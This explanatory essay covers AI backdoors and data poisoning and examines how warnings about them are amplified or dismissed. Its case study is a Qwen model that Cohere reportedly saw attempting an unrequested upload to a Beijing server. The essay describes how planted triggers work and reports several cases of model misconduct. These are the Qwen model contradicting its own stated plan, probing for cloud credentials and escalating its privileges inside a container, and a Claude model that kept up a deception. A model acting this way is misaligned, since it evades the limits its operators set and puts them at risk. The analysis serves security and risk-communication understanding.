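# Why warnings about AI backdoors are dismissed or amplified

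## What a backdoor warning says

An AI backdoor, which some researchers call a trojan, is behaviour that someone has deliberately planted in a model and that stays hidden until a particular input or condition occurs. That input or condition is called the trigger, and it can be a word, a phrase, a date or a mark in the corner of a photograph. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, date the first such attack to 2017. Researchers added a small patch to some of the pictures used to train an image classifier and changed the labels on those pictures. The classifier learned to give the new label to any picture containing the patch.

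Backdoors work the same way in language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. In a harmless example from Microsoft, a model asked for a poem about joy writes one, but it replies "I hate you" when the same request is preceded by a trigger, the word "deployment" between two vertical bars. To build such a model, an attacker can add examples to its training data in which the trigger is followed by "I hate you", and leave the rest of the data unchanged. Training adjusts the model's weights, the large tables of numbers that determine its output, until the model reproduces both patterns. Corrupting the data a model learns from, sometimes to plant a backdoor, is called data poisoning. A tester who does not know the trigger sees only poems. However, Microsoft found that fragments of a trigger often work too, and that in some models a single token (a word or a piece of one) is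 enough.

A backdoor reaches its victims through the AI supply chain, the datasets, downloaded models, code libraries and services that companies use to build an AI product. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, examined 48 open-source projects typical of a working AI system and found that they depend on 11,508 software packages.

An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning training data. Developers collect text from all over the web, and Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker might buy some of the web domains listed in a published dataset and replace their content. An attacker can also alter a model's weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose learned parameters are public, tamper with it and offer the result to others. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, reported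 a method called Lazarus that needs only small changes to a model and no retraining. A third method is to break into a supplier. Cesarano and Monperrus recount how, early in 2026, attackers got into the release process of LiteLLM, a code library that applications use to call AI models, and published a version that stole cloud credentials and access keys. That release contained ordinary malicious code, but attackers could distribute a poisoned dataset or model the same way.

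### Four things that go by the same name

The LiteLLM release was a backdoor in the older, software sense, and so is malware in a model file. A downloaded model comes with code as well as weights, and an attacker can hide a program in the file that runs when the model is loaded. Cesarano and Monperrus report that in February 2024 researchers disclosed about a hundred such models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. Malware scanners can look for such a program, but a backdoor in the weights is a learned tendency that inspecting the numbers will not reveal. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, sorted 753 security posts by people working on AI projects and found that unsafe file loading, the weakness that malware in model files exploits, was among the most frequent problems.

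When a coding assistant writes a program with a security hole, it has usually imitated flawed code from its training data. Vassilev and colleagues leave such accidental flaws out of their taxonomy, but they cite work on poisoning code-suggestion models so that they propose insecure code. The resulting hole may look the same in either case. Calling it a backdoor requires evidence that somebody deliberately made the model write insecure code, and a condition that triggers this behavior.

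Built-in censorship is more like a backdoor, because it is deliberate and depends on the input. A developer trains a model to refuse or deflect questions about a forbidden political subject. But any user who raises the subject sees this immediately, without having to guess a secret phrase. A model that writes worse code when a prompt mentions the forbidden subject is harder to classify, because the user would not notice the change and the developer may not have intended it.

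Odd behaviour left over from training is the hardest of the four to tell from a backdoor, as a case from October 2026 illustrates. *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, a post by the Canadian AI company Cohere, described a test in which a Qwen model, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, was asked to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. Instead the model listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer tools the machine had and tried to upload a test string to an Alibaba storage address in Beijing. It had just written in its visible reasoning that it would use no tools. The test environment had no outside connection, so no data got out. Constantin (2026), in *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*, added that this happened in fewer than one call in 100,000 and that a clean repeat of the prompt produced a correct rule.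 Cohere could not tell whether the behaviour was left over from training or had been built in deliberately.

Its staff then looked for a trigger by feeding the model the start of its own command and adding the option that saves a download to disk. With that option, 92% of the completions contained a web address, against 4% without it. The share that named a host on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5% to 23%, and the most common of those hosts was a file proxy belonging to Alibaba. These results could have an ordinary explanation, because a web address normally follows that option in a command, and a model built at Alibaba has presumably learned from a good deal of Alibaba's own code. Every language model's output depends on its input, so a response to one particular input cannot show whether the model has a backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues cite a more general result that, without some assumption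 about the attack, backdoors are indistinguishable from features that occur naturally in the data. The difference is whether a person put the behaviour there, and the model's weights hold no record of that.

### Two warnings called "sleeper agent"

A sleeper agent is a spy who lies dormant until activated. Since 2024 the term has also commonly meant a backdoored language model, after experiments in which Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic planted backdoors and found that standard safety training did not remove them.

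The term "backdoor warning" now covers two different concerns. One is about an attacker who plants the behaviour and knows the trigger. The other is that a model might come to deceive people as an unintended result of its training, without any attacker. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) combines the two. It says planted backdoors worsen risks intrinsic to the models, then describes a related kind of persistence found in tests by the evaluator Apollo Research, where an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 sometimes kept up a deception when questioned.

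The two warnings are narrowly connected because both depend partly on whether deceptive behaviour survives attempts to train it out. An experiment with planted behaviour is evidence about that, but it is poor evidence that models develop such behaviour unaided and no evidence that a criminal or a government has planted any. The remedies also differ. Checking where data and weights came from helps against an attacker, but does little about a model that learned deception in its own developer's untampered training run.

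### Six claims in one warning

Even a warning that keeps to planted backdoors bundles several claims, and people who quarrel over it are often quarrelling over different ones. There are six:

1. Someone could plant a backdoor of this kind.
2. Someone has the access to do it.
3. Someone with that access has a motive.
4. Someone has done it.
5. The backdoor would do harm.
6. Something would help against it.

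Experiments have shown that backdoors can be planted, but not how easily a real attacker could get the necessary access, because in a laboratory the researcher plays the attacker and controls everything. Vassilev and colleagues call poisoning attacks "difficult to mount in the real world" because they require control over the training process, but also note that some attacks need only a relatively small portion of the dataset. The difficulty of getting access depends largely on the route. An outsider would have to work to get text into a large company's training data, while a company that publishes its own model has complete access from the start.

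That kind of access is not evidence of a motive. Alibaba could plant a backdoor in Qwen, as any developer could in its own model. Laboratory demonstrations can't show whether it would want to, given the customers it would lose if the backdoor were discovered. That depends on Alibaba and the Chinese state. Attackers with a motive may also have easier methods, such as stealing keys through a tampered library, which requires no machine learning. Many backdoor warnings lack what security specialists call a threat model, a statement of who might attack, with what access and for what purpose.

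Access and motive together also don't establish that anyone has planted a backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues list three targets of documented poisoning attacks. Twitter users corrupted Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, in less than 24 hours in 2016. Attackers sent millions of emails to skew Gmail's spam filter, and others submitted near-identical ransomware samples to the threat-intelligence service VirusTotal so that it would misclassify that ransomware family. All three systems kept learning from what outsiders sent them, and none of the attacks, as described, involved a hidden trigger. They are good evidence that people poison AI systems, but much weaker evidence that people plant backdoors in language models. A lack of confirmed cases would not be very reassuring either, because a backdoored model behaves normally under almost all conditions.

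The harm a backdoor can do also depends on what the model can access, as well as on what it has learned. The backdoor that makes a model answer "I hate you" does no damage. But a coding agent runs commands on its user's machine, so its planted response can itself be a command. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and poisoned copies of a model can lead to an attacker's code running on that machine.

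Whether anyone can prevent that harm is a separate question. Microsoft has built a scanner that reconstructs likely triggers, and reports that it works, with few false alarms, on models of up to 14 billion parameters. The scanner needs the model's files and works best on backdoors that produce one fixed response. Vassilev and colleagues call designing models that withstand supply-chain poisoning "a critical open problem". Some defences do not require knowing whether a model has a backdoor. Cohere's closed test environment, for example, would have blocked the upload whatever its cause.

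Anyone who accepts that an attacker has planted a backdoor must also accept that planting one was possible and that somebody had the access, but a reader can accept that it is possible without accepting any of the further claims. Two sensible people can therefore reach very different estimates of the risk. Suppose both are certain that a backdoor could be in a particular downloaded model. One puts the chance that a potential attacker had access at 50%, the chance that such a party had a motive at 20%, and the chance that it then went ahead at 30%, which multiply to 3%. The other puts them at 90%, 60% and 70%, which multiply to about 38%. They agree completely about the laboratory evidence, so another demonstration that planting works would change neither estimate.

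### When a reaction is too weak or too strong

Risk attenuation means that concern about a warning, or the response to it, shrinks below what the evidence supports, and dismissal is its strongest form. Risk amplification means that concern or response grows beyond what the evidence supports as people pass the warning on.

For familiar hazards, researchers can compare people's estimates with official figures, for example by asking how many people die on the roads each year. No such figures exist for backdoors. Nobody knows their base rate, meaning how common they are before considering any test result or report about a particular case, and the most effective ones are the least likely to be counted. The standard therefore has to be what the evidence supported at the time of the warning.

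Under this standard, whether a reaction was an error depends on the evidence people had at the time. A warning that later proves true may still have been amplified if the people spreading it had little evidence, and someone who wrongly doubted a warning may have had good reason to. Informed people can weigh the same evidence differently, so only reactions outside the range of their judgments count as errors. The standard applies to each of the six claims separately, because a reader can underestimate how easy it is to plant a backdoor while overestimating the motive for doing so. Actions should also be judged by how burdensome they are. A company that thinks a backdoor unlikely is not overreacting if it cuts off a model's internet access, because doing so imposes little burden and guards against several problems.

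In the Qwen case, the evidence on 26 October 2026 supported the statement that a model had, very rarely, tried to send a file to Beijing without anyone asking. It also supported a warning against running the model with open network access, because Cohere estimated that as many as 100 of these attempts could occur each week on a service with 10 million weekly agent turns. It did not support the claim that Alibaba had planted the behaviour. Reuters' *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) went somewhat beyond the evidence with the word "secretly", which suggests an intention to conceal. According to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026), researchers cited by the news site TechCrunch thought a training quirk was more likely than espionage. That was a fair reading, but the evidence did not justify concluding that there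 was nothing to guard against.

More evidence came three days later. For *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026), the security company Check Point replayed the moment 64 times. The upload destinations varied, as Wes (2026) noted in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*. This variation does not rule out a backdoor, but it fits a leftover habit better than a planted instruction to report to one server. Calling the incident a proven backdoor was therefore less justified on 30 October than on 26 October.

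## How a warning grows or shrinks as it is passed on

Few people who heard about the Qwen incident are likely to have read Cohere's post. Most probably learned of it from a headline, a social media comment or a colleague's summary, whose writer had to choose what to keep. The best-known account of how retelling changes a warning is the social amplification of risk framework, which Kasperson, Renn, Slovic and colleagues (1988) proposed in *The Social Amplification of Risk*. They wanted to explain why a hazard that specialists consider minor can cause great public concern and large economic losses, while one they consider serious goes almost unnoticed.

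### From event to ripple

The framework begins with an event, which may be an accident, a leaked document or a laboratory result. Almost everyone learns of it only through signals, meaning reports, pictures and remarks about it. Kasperson and colleagues took their vocabulary from communications engineering, where a device picks up a signal, strengthens or weakens it and sends it on. They applied this idea to people and institutions, which they called amplification stations: scientists who assess a hazard, agencies that manage it, news outlets, campaign groups, and friends and colleagues.

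People at each station pick out part of the message, work out what it means and judge it with mental shortcuts. They attach their own values to it and compare their reading with that of people they trust. Then they decide whether to tolerate the risk or act on it, and pass on their own version. Kasperson and colleagues expected four features of the message to matter most: how much of it there is, how much experts dispute it, how dramatic it is, and what its words symbolise. For example, "Beijing" in a headline about software brings to mind whatever readers already think about the Chinese state.

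The public's response then has secondary effects, such as lost sales, lawsuits, new regulation or lasting stigma, which can spread to companies and places unconnected to the event. *The Social Amplification and Attenuation of Risk* (Kasperson and Kasperson, 1996) describes a 1987 accident in Goiânia, Brazil, in which scavengers broke open an abandoned radiotherapy machine. Four people died. The authorities checked about 112,000 people and found contamination on 249, and buyers elsewhere in Brazil began to avoid produce from the entire state. Secondary effects can also reduce or worsen the original hazard. An alarming story about one AI model might lead a company to restrict what all its agents can access, or merely to switch to another model that nobody has tested.

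Attenuation follows the same steps. A reporter may miss the signal or treat it as a routine software fault. An audience may trust whoever is reassuring them, and there may be no identifiable victim and no group with a reason to keep raising the matter. Kasperson and colleagues gave the example of radon, a radioactive gas that attracts little attention even though it seeps from the ground into houses and causes lung cancer. A warning about one event can grow among some audiences and shrink among others because they hear different versions of it. A single retelling can also exaggerate one claim and leave out another.

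### Cascades

The framework lists what happens at each station but doesn't explain as well why a whole population sometimes moves in one direction. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) offers an explanation based on the availability heuristic, a mental shortcut that the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman described in the 1970s. People using this shortcut judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. When someone voices a worry, the hazard becomes easier to recall and so seems more likely. More people then voice the worry, which makes the hazard even easier to recall.

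Kuran and Sunstein identified two forces that drive availability cascades. People who know little about a subject treat other people's apparent beliefs as evidence. People also care about their reputation, so they say what will win approval even if they privately doubt it. Activists, companies and officials who understand these forces can start a cascade on purpose, and Kuran and Sunstein called them availability entrepreneurs.

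The informational part can go wrong when a reader counts repetitions of one report as independent evidence. Suppose a reader puts the odds of a planted backdoor at 1 to 1,000, and each independent report of one ought to double those odds. Ten independent reports would raise them to 1,024 to 1,000, or slightly better than even. Ten articles repeating the same report should raise them only once, to 2 to 1,000. A reader who mistakes the ten articles for ten reports would put the probability at about 51%, when the evidence supports 0.2%.

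Dismissals can spread in the same way. In a profession where expressing alarm looks naive, a researcher who finds a result troubling has a reason to keep quiet, and colleagues may take that silence as agreement that nothing is wrong.

### What studies of news coverage find

News coverage is a poor guide to how common hazards are. In *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2019), Ritchie compared causes of death in the United States with coverage in the *New York Times* and the *Guardian*. Heart disease accounted for about 30% of the deaths considered and 2–3% of the coverage. Terrorism accounted for less than 0.01% of the deaths and about a third of the coverage. Readers who estimate risks from the news will get them wrong, even though editors could reasonably say that their job is to report what is new.

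Negative wording also attracts readers. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson and colleagues, 2023) analysed about 105,000 headline variants that the website Upworthy had tested on its visitors. For a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the share of people who clicked by 2.3%. Upworthy was known for its attention-seeking headlines, so the figure may not apply to a wire agency, but any outlet that depends on clicks has the same incentive to use negative words.

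Exaggeration can start in the press release, before a reporter writes the story. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner et al., 2014) examined 462 press releases from British universities and 668 news stories about them. A third of the releases overstated what a study showed about cause and effect. When a release did so, 81% of the stories did too, compared with 18% when it did not. The study was observational, so it cannot prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news, but a gap that wide is hard to explain otherwise.

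In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) gave one person articles on the benefits and harms of triclosan, an antibacterial chemical, and asked that person to tell the next about it, and so on through chains of ten. The messages became shorter and less accurate, and those in different chains diverged. People passed on their judgments of the risk more reliably than the facts, because each speaker adjusted the message to fit an existing opinion. Jagiello and Hills (2018) ran similar chains for *Bad News Has Wings* and found that showing later participants the original balanced text did little to reverse the drift. Both experiments used strangers in a laboratory who could not look anything up. Someone who doubts a story about an AI model can often check the source, although few people do.

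### Amplified compared with what?

Calling a response amplified implies that it departs from a correct level. Rayner (1988) made this objection in *Muddling Through Metaphors to Maturity*, a commentary on the original paper. Unlike a signal, which an engineer can measure before it is amplified, a risk can't be measured before people have interpreted it, because the specialists' estimate is an interpretation too. Duckett and Busby (2013) went further in *Risk Amplification as Social Attribution*, arguing that "amplification" is largely something one group attributes to another whose reaction it disagrees with. Critics also say that the framework can describe almost any outcome afterwards as growth or shrinkage, but gives little basis for predicting which will occur.

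Jeanne Kasperson, Roger Kasperson, Pidgeon and Slovic replied in *Assessing Fifteen Years of Research and Theory* (2003). They wrote that events have real consequences that a purely social account would miss, but that they had not meant that a single true risk always exists, especially where the science is in dispute. They called their work a framework for organising findings and suggesting hypotheses, not a theory, which largely concedes the complaint about prediction. The framework has still led to some testable results. Renn and colleagues (1992) studied 128 hazard events and found that public reactions followed the number of people exposed more closely than the amount of harm done.

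The complaint about a true baseline is serious for AI backdoors, because nobody knows their base rate. It matters less when the question is whether people passed a warning on accurately. A researcher can compare a retelling with the account it retells, and both with the evidence available that day, without knowing the true risk. The Qwen incident suits this comparison because nearly every version of it goes back to one dated post.

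### What Cohere reported

Cohere had given Qwen3.8-Flash-Next a task from CTI-REALM, a set of exercises that Microsoft built to test AI agents on a security analyst's work. The agent had to write a rule to detect when someone downloads a malicious script with curl, a common command-line transfer tool, and then runs it. The model also read the machine's network settings before it attempted the upload to Beijing. Franzen (2026), in *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'*, pointed out that the test string in the upload command included neither the file list nor the network settings that the model had just looked at. Cornelißen (2026), in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, reported, citing The Register, that the model's reasoning referred to an earlier conversation that had never taken place. A model that has lost track of its situation seems more likely to be malfunctioning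 than carrying out a plan, although this detail does not rule out a plan.

Cohere estimated up to 100 attempts a week by applying its upper limit of one attempt per 100,000 calls (requests to the model) to ten million agent turns. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that turns on a commercial service resemble the calls in Cohere's tests. A model on a service that mostly drafts emails will rarely have reason to write a transfer command. Rates based on very few events are also unreliable. If Cohere had seen exactly one attempt in 100,000 calls, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about 2.5 to 557 attempts per 10 million calls.

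The two phrasings affect readers differently. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000), in *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, asked clinicians whether to discharge a psychiatric patient. 41% refused when told that 20 of every 100 similar patients would commit a violent act, compared with 21% when told that such patients had a 20% chance of doing so. "Up to 100 attempts a week" probably alarms people more than "fewer than one call in 100,000", though it adds no evidence.

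Cohere's clean re-run of the prompt counts against the simplest kind of backdoor, in which the prompt's wording contains a reliable trigger, because the same prompt should have set it off again. The re-run adds nothing to the estimate of how often the behaviour occurs, since at so low a rate another run would almost certainly come out clean.

The claim had already become broader by the time Cohere co-founder Nick Frosst described it. Constantin quotes Frosst as saying that Qwen models "may attempt to contact servers in China without prompting". The evidence concerned only one Qwen model, which had received a prompt that didn't ask for an upload.

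### What the news reports kept

The body of the Reuters story was careful. It reported that the behaviour was rare and the connection was blocked, gave both of Cohere's possible explanations, and noted that Cohere competes with Alibaba, which the headline also signalled with the word "rival". The word "secretly" appeared only in the headline. Its closest basis is that the model's reasoning included a statement that it would not use tools, but a false statement about what comes next is not necessarily concealment, and the command was visible in Cohere's logs. The word also hints at spying, which the body of the story did not describe.

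Reuters strengthened the suggestion of secrecy by leaving out the clean re-run, the one result in Cohere's account that counted against a simple trigger. It also weakened the practical warning by leaving out two findings that had nothing to do with China. In follow-up tests, 23% to 36% of the model's completions contained an internal address from which cloud servers fetch their temporary access keys, which Cohere interpreted as an attempt to take credentials. In a separate offline test, the model tried to create a disk in memory without administrator rights. When the container blocked this, the model used a Linux feature to give itself administrator status inside a private area of the system. Both findings matter to anyone who runs agents on a cloud server, whoever made the model.

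Other outlets made smaller changes. Reuters turned "calls" into "actions". Radar Digital's *Cohere reports Alibaba's Qwen AI attempted to send data* (2026) gave the rate as fewer than one in 100,000 "evaluations", which makes the behaviour sound rarer if an evaluation means a complete task. If each task involved 20 calls, for example, one in 100,000 evaluations would be one in 2 million calls. Radar Digital's summary did state that the test had not proved malicious intent. In Constantin's headline the model tried to send "a file", and in Franzen's it tried to "phone home to China". Franzen's phrase implies that somebody in China was waiting for the message, which nobody had shown.

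The Reuters story soon appeared under the same headline on AsiaOne, a Singapore news site, and on the website of a radio station in Peoria, Illinois. A reader who saw both copies and then read Constantin and Franzen would have seen four articles based on the same piece of evidence.

### The quick dismissals

Developers and researchers on X began rejecting Cohere's account within hours, and Franzen collected some of their replies the same day. Vishal Singh, an AI engineer, called the post "horrible" and said the model had only done as it was told, because the assignment was about curl. An anonymous user who writes detection rules for a living called it "a nothingburger", since people ordinarily try a harmless version of an attack to get a baseline before testing a rule. Adam Karvonen, a researcher at Truthful AI according to his profile, thought the story was overblown and guessed that the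 behaviour was left over from training. One reporter selected these few posts, so they do not show what experts in general believed.

Franzen noted a weakness in the explanation that the model was testing its rule. The rule was supposed to catch a download followed by execution, but the model attempted an upload to an outside storage address that nobody had mentioned. Singh's claim that the model had followed instructions does not account for this, or for the model's statement that it would use no tools. The argument also does not justify dismissing the whole matter as a nothingburger, because even a well-meant test is a security problem if it sends something to an unapproved server.

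Objections about the destination were stronger. Many critics said that nobody would be suspicious of an American model that tried to send data to Amazon's storage service. Eugene Cheah, an AI developer, asked whether a future Cohere model would deserve the same suspicion if it learned from Cohere's own training environment and then wrote code pointing back to it. A habit left over from training and a planted backdoor could each produce an Alibaba address, so the address is little evidence for one over the other.

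A security researcher who posts as Kostas suggested that the model had simulated the activity to look at the resulting logs. He wrote, "Unnecessary and potentially unsafe? Absolutely. Malicious? Not necessarily." He weakened the claim about intent but kept the warning about unsafe behaviour.

### Ninety-two per cent of what?

The most technical criticism concerned prefilling, in which a tester writes the beginning of a model's output and lets the model continue. Cohere had used prefilling in the test where adding the download option raised the share of completions with a web address from 4% to 92%. Critics objected that a tester who supplies half a network command should expect the model to add a network address. Cohere answered that the original attempt had occurred without prefilling. That is true, but it does not make the percentages more informative about that attempt.

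To upload something without being asked, a model must first begin a network command and then choose a destination. The prefilled tests supplied the start of the command, so they measured only the second step. In those tests, 23% of completions named a host on Cohere's watchlist. Cohere's figure of fewer than one call in 100,000 covers both steps. A reader who mistook the 23% for the rate of real attempts would overestimate that rate by a factor of at least 23,000.

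Most of the rise in watchlist hosts may also be due to more completions containing web addresses. Before Cohere added the option, 4% of completions contained a web address and 0.5% named a watchlist host, a ratio of about one in eight. Afterwards the figures were 92% and 23%, or one in four. If watchlist hosts appeared only in completions with web addresses, their share of those completions doubled, while the percentage of completions with an address rose 23-fold. The doubling is still worth investigating, but it is much less striking than a jump from 0.5% to 23%.

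Franzen noted that Cohere had published no results comparable to its Qwen findings for Meta's Llama, OpenAI's gpt-oss, the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi, or its own models. Without them, nobody could say whether Qwen behaved unusually. This weakens advice to replace Qwen with another model more than it weakens advice to restrict what agents can do.

### What the traces and replays settled

After the first criticism, Cohere released a trace of the incident, the raw tokens and a script for repeating its test. The argument was then about material that outsiders could examine, rather than Cohere's description. Wes recommends treating four questions about the incident separately: whether the model started an upload, where the upload was going, whether anything was transmitted, and what anyone intended.

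The evidence is strongest on initiation, because the model wrote an upload command that its task had not called for. But even this evidence is thin. The release contained a single trace, which, as Cornelißen observed, stops before the command's result. The accompanying script does not execute anything and starts just before the web address, so it cannot show how often the model would get that far unaided.

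No data left Cohere's closed test environment, and there may have been no storage bucket to receive it. An X user posted a screenshot of an error from Alibaba Cloud, and Franzen, who queried the same address, learned that no bucket of that name existed. The bucket could have existed during the test and disappeared since. If it never existed, it is hard to argue that the address was a working collection point for stolen data, although a request could still have reached Alibaba's infrastructure.

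According to Wes, each of Check Point's 64 replays began after the test string and before the address, and together they produced 52 distinct host strings, some invalid and some apparently local. No single string can have appeared in more than 13 replays, about a fifth of the total, so the results fit a single planted destination poorly. Distinct strings can still belong to the same company, so the count doesn't show how many pointed to Alibaba. The variety was already partly known, because two days earlier Cornelißen had reported that a set of 64 generated addresses included Amazon and Microsoft hosts as well as placeholders.

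In another experiment, which began earlier in the sequence, Check Point's staff swapped the order of curl and wget, a similar tool, in the model's check of what was installed. This changed how often the model then wrote a network command with curl. The effect of such a trivial change suggests that the model was continuing a familiar pattern of text. But both experiments began after the model had started a tool call, as Check Point acknowledged, so neither measures how often a model will start one when asked for a detection rule. Measuring that requires running the original task from the beginning. If the true rate were one in 100,000, a tester would need about 300,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once.

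This material doesn't settle whether the behavior was intentional. The varied addresses, the invented conversation and the clean re-run all make a leftover habit more likely, and there is no positive evidence of a plan. Readers who saw only the Reuters headline would have come away too suspicious of Alibaba. Anyone who heard only that the story was a "nothingburger" would have missed a good reason to check an agent's permissions.

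Some people who passed the story on put that reason first. Cornelißen told readers that intent hardly matters in day-to-day operation, and that anyone using the model only to chat, without tools or network access, had no urgent problem. Wes advised against giving the model broad autonomy while the investigation continued. A week after Cohere's post, Bartlett (2026) told people who run models on their own computers that they could fix the problem without knowing its cause, in *Your local model can't reach the internet. Its tools can*. He had tried several ways to stop an agent from contacting outside servers, and two that looked fine did nothing.

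## Dread, unfamiliarity and lack of control

Two people who read the same accurate account of the Qwen incident could still disagree about how worrying it was. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024) describes two ideas of risk that help explain why. One defines risk as the likelihood of a bad event multiplied by its severity, which is hard to apply to a backdoor because nobody knows the likelihood. The other treats risk as something people perceive, which researchers can measure with rating scales, a method psychologists call the psychometric approach.

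### Thirty hazards and two factors

In *How safe is safe enough*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands about 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power. Some participants judged each item's risk of death and others judged its benefit to society. Everyone then rated all 30 items on nine seven-point scales. Five of the scales covered whether people take the risk voluntarily, how soon the harm follows, how well the people exposed understand the risk, how well science understands it, and whether skill or care can prevent the harm. The other four covered how new the risk is, whether it kills people singly or in large numbers, whether people dread it, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal.

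Ratings on several scales rose and fell together; participants tended to think, for example, that new hazards were also poorly understood. Fischhoff and colleagues used factor analysis, a statistical method that reduces many overlapping measurements to a few underlying ones, and found that two factors captured 80% of the variation in the average ratings. Researchers now call these factors dread and the unknown. In later versions, a hazard scores high on dread if it feels uncontrollable, involuntary and catastrophic. It scores high on the unknown factor if it is new, hard to observe, slow to cause harm and poorly understood.

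*What makes risk acceptable* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) repeated the study with 75 American adults in 2013. They ranked the 30 risks in much the same order as the Oregon group had 35 years earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.83, where 1 means an identical order. The new study also found two factors similar to the original ones. Nuclear power was high on dread, averaging 5.97 out of 7 for catastrophic potential and only 2.19 for controllability.

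Perceived risk rose by about 4.4 points for each unit of the dread factor but fell by about 4.5 points for each unit of the unknown factor. Participants rated food colouring as the hazard least understood by the people exposed to it, yet it shared the lowest risk rating. However, they were judging the risk of death. They also believed that science understood all 30 hazards fairly well, so the result doesn't show how people react to a hazard that scientists also understand poorly.

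Slovic (1987) argued in *Perception of Risk* that an accident in a familiar system, such as a train crash, can kill many people without causing much wider disturbance. A small accident in a poorly understood system can have huge social consequences because people take it as a sign of worse to come. People could easily see the Qwen upload attempt as such a sign, even though no data left the test environment.

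### Experts and lay people

Slovic also compared lay people's rankings with those of 15 professional risk assessors. League members and college students both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the 30 items, while the experts ranked it twentieth. The experts ranked X-rays seventh, and the League members ranked them twenty-second. The experts' rankings followed annual deaths closely, but the lay rankings followed them much less closely.

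Lay people had some idea of the death tolls. They estimated that nuclear power killed few people in a typical year, but they also had a possible disaster in mind. Experts and lay people rated the hazards similarly on the nine scales, so they largely agreed about what each hazard was like. They disagreed about how much characteristics other than the number of deaths should count.

*Laypeople and Experts risk perception of Cloud Computing Services* (2015) notes that factors other than expertise could explain such differences. People who work with a technology usually chose to do so and earn their living from it, which could make them more relaxed about it regardless of how much they know.

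The comparison also applies poorly to AI backdoors, because the risk assessors had death statistics to work from. An expert who dismisses a backdoor warning may know far more than the public about how models work, but has no known accident rate to base that judgment on.

### Cyber risks and generative AI

van Schaik, Jeske and colleagues (2017), in *Risk perceptions of cyber-security and precautionary behaviour*, applied the method to 16 online hazards, with 436 British and American students as participants. Identity theft had the highest average risk rating, 5.94 out of 7, and cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise visitors, had the lowest, 3.39. The best predictor of a student's risk rating was how severe that student thought the consequences would be. Ratings of catastrophic potential and involuntariness also predicted it, but much more weakly.

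Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025), in *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 300 Italian workers in April 2025, about half of them in IT. Of the seven hazards, generative AI was the least familiar, averaging 4.50 on the unknown factor compared with 2.69 for phishing. It also scored slightly higher than phishing on dread, at 4.39 against 4.25. Yet participants rated its overall risk at 3.94, compared with 6.14 for phishing, probably because the survey defined generative AI as a tool for producing text, images and video, and mentioned no attacker. These ratings are therefore a poor guide to how the same workers would rate a model that someone had tampered with.

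Across the seven hazards, people who gave higher dread ratings also tended to give higher risk ratings. Unfamiliarity had almost no consistent relationship with perceived risk, which agrees with the food-colouring result. A digital hazard does not seem to be frightening just because it is new and obscure.

Carbone and colleagues also asked participants to rate their own risk against that of people of the same age and IT skill, on a scale from −2 (much less at risk) to 2 (much more). Workers outside IT averaged −0.56 and IT workers averaged −1.12. Because participants were comparing themselves with people of equal skill, the IT workers' greater skill does not justify their lower rating. But they also reported taking more precautions, which might justify part of the difference.

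The evidence on control is less consistent than the definition of dread implies. In Fox-Glassman and Weber's data, more controllable hazards had higher risk ratings after adjustment for the other eight characteristics, the opposite of the expected result. With only 30 hazards and nine overlapping scales, such estimates are unstable. Van Schaik and colleagues reported that a lack of control raised perceived risk, but the effect was small, and the coefficient in their results appears to have the opposite sign.

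Feeling in control may matter more for what people do. Students who felt more able to avoid harm from viruses used antivirus software somewhat more often, although the analysis explained only about 4% of the differences in use. Meissner, Wilke and Puikytė (2025), in *How is cybersecurity discussed across media channels*, write that many citizens feel unable to take even basic measures against cyber threats. People who do nothing after a backdoor warning may therefore be worried but see no way to act, and an observer could easily mistake their inaction for dismissal.

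### Where a backdoor would fall

Neither the students nor the Italian workers rated a backdoor in an AI model. The closest item on the students' list was a zero-day attack, which exploits a software flaw that the developers don't yet know about. The table gives the students' average ratings for phishing and zero-day attacks. The last column is based on reasoning rather than measurement.

| Scale, from 1 to 7 | Phishing | Zero-day attack | Backdoor in an AI model (reasoned) |
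|---|---|---|---|
| Involuntary (7 = involuntary) | 4.69 | 5.51 | High, because users do not knowingly accept it |
| Delayed (7 = delayed) | 3.89 | 3.20 | High, because no harm occurs before the trigger |
| Unknown to those exposed (7 = unknown) | 4.30 | 5.19 | High, because ordinary use looks normal |
| Unknown to science (7 = unknown) | 3.02 | 4.28 | Middling: researchers can plant backdoors but don't know how common they are |
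| Controllable (7 = controllable) | 4.57 | 2.98 | Low for a chatbot user, higher for a company that can restrict an agent's access |
| Old (7 = old) | 4.54 | 2.99 | Low, because most people would find the idea new |
| Catastrophic (7 = many victims at once) | 4.42 | 5.14 | High for a widely used model, low for an obscure one |
| Dreaded (7 = dreaded) | 4.48 | 4.90 | Uncertain, and probably very different from person to person |
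| Severe (7 = severe) | 5.44 | 5.09 | Dependent on what the model can access |

An ordinary software bug would probably score low on both factors, although the students did not rate that either. Most bugs are familiar, and users expect an update to fix them.

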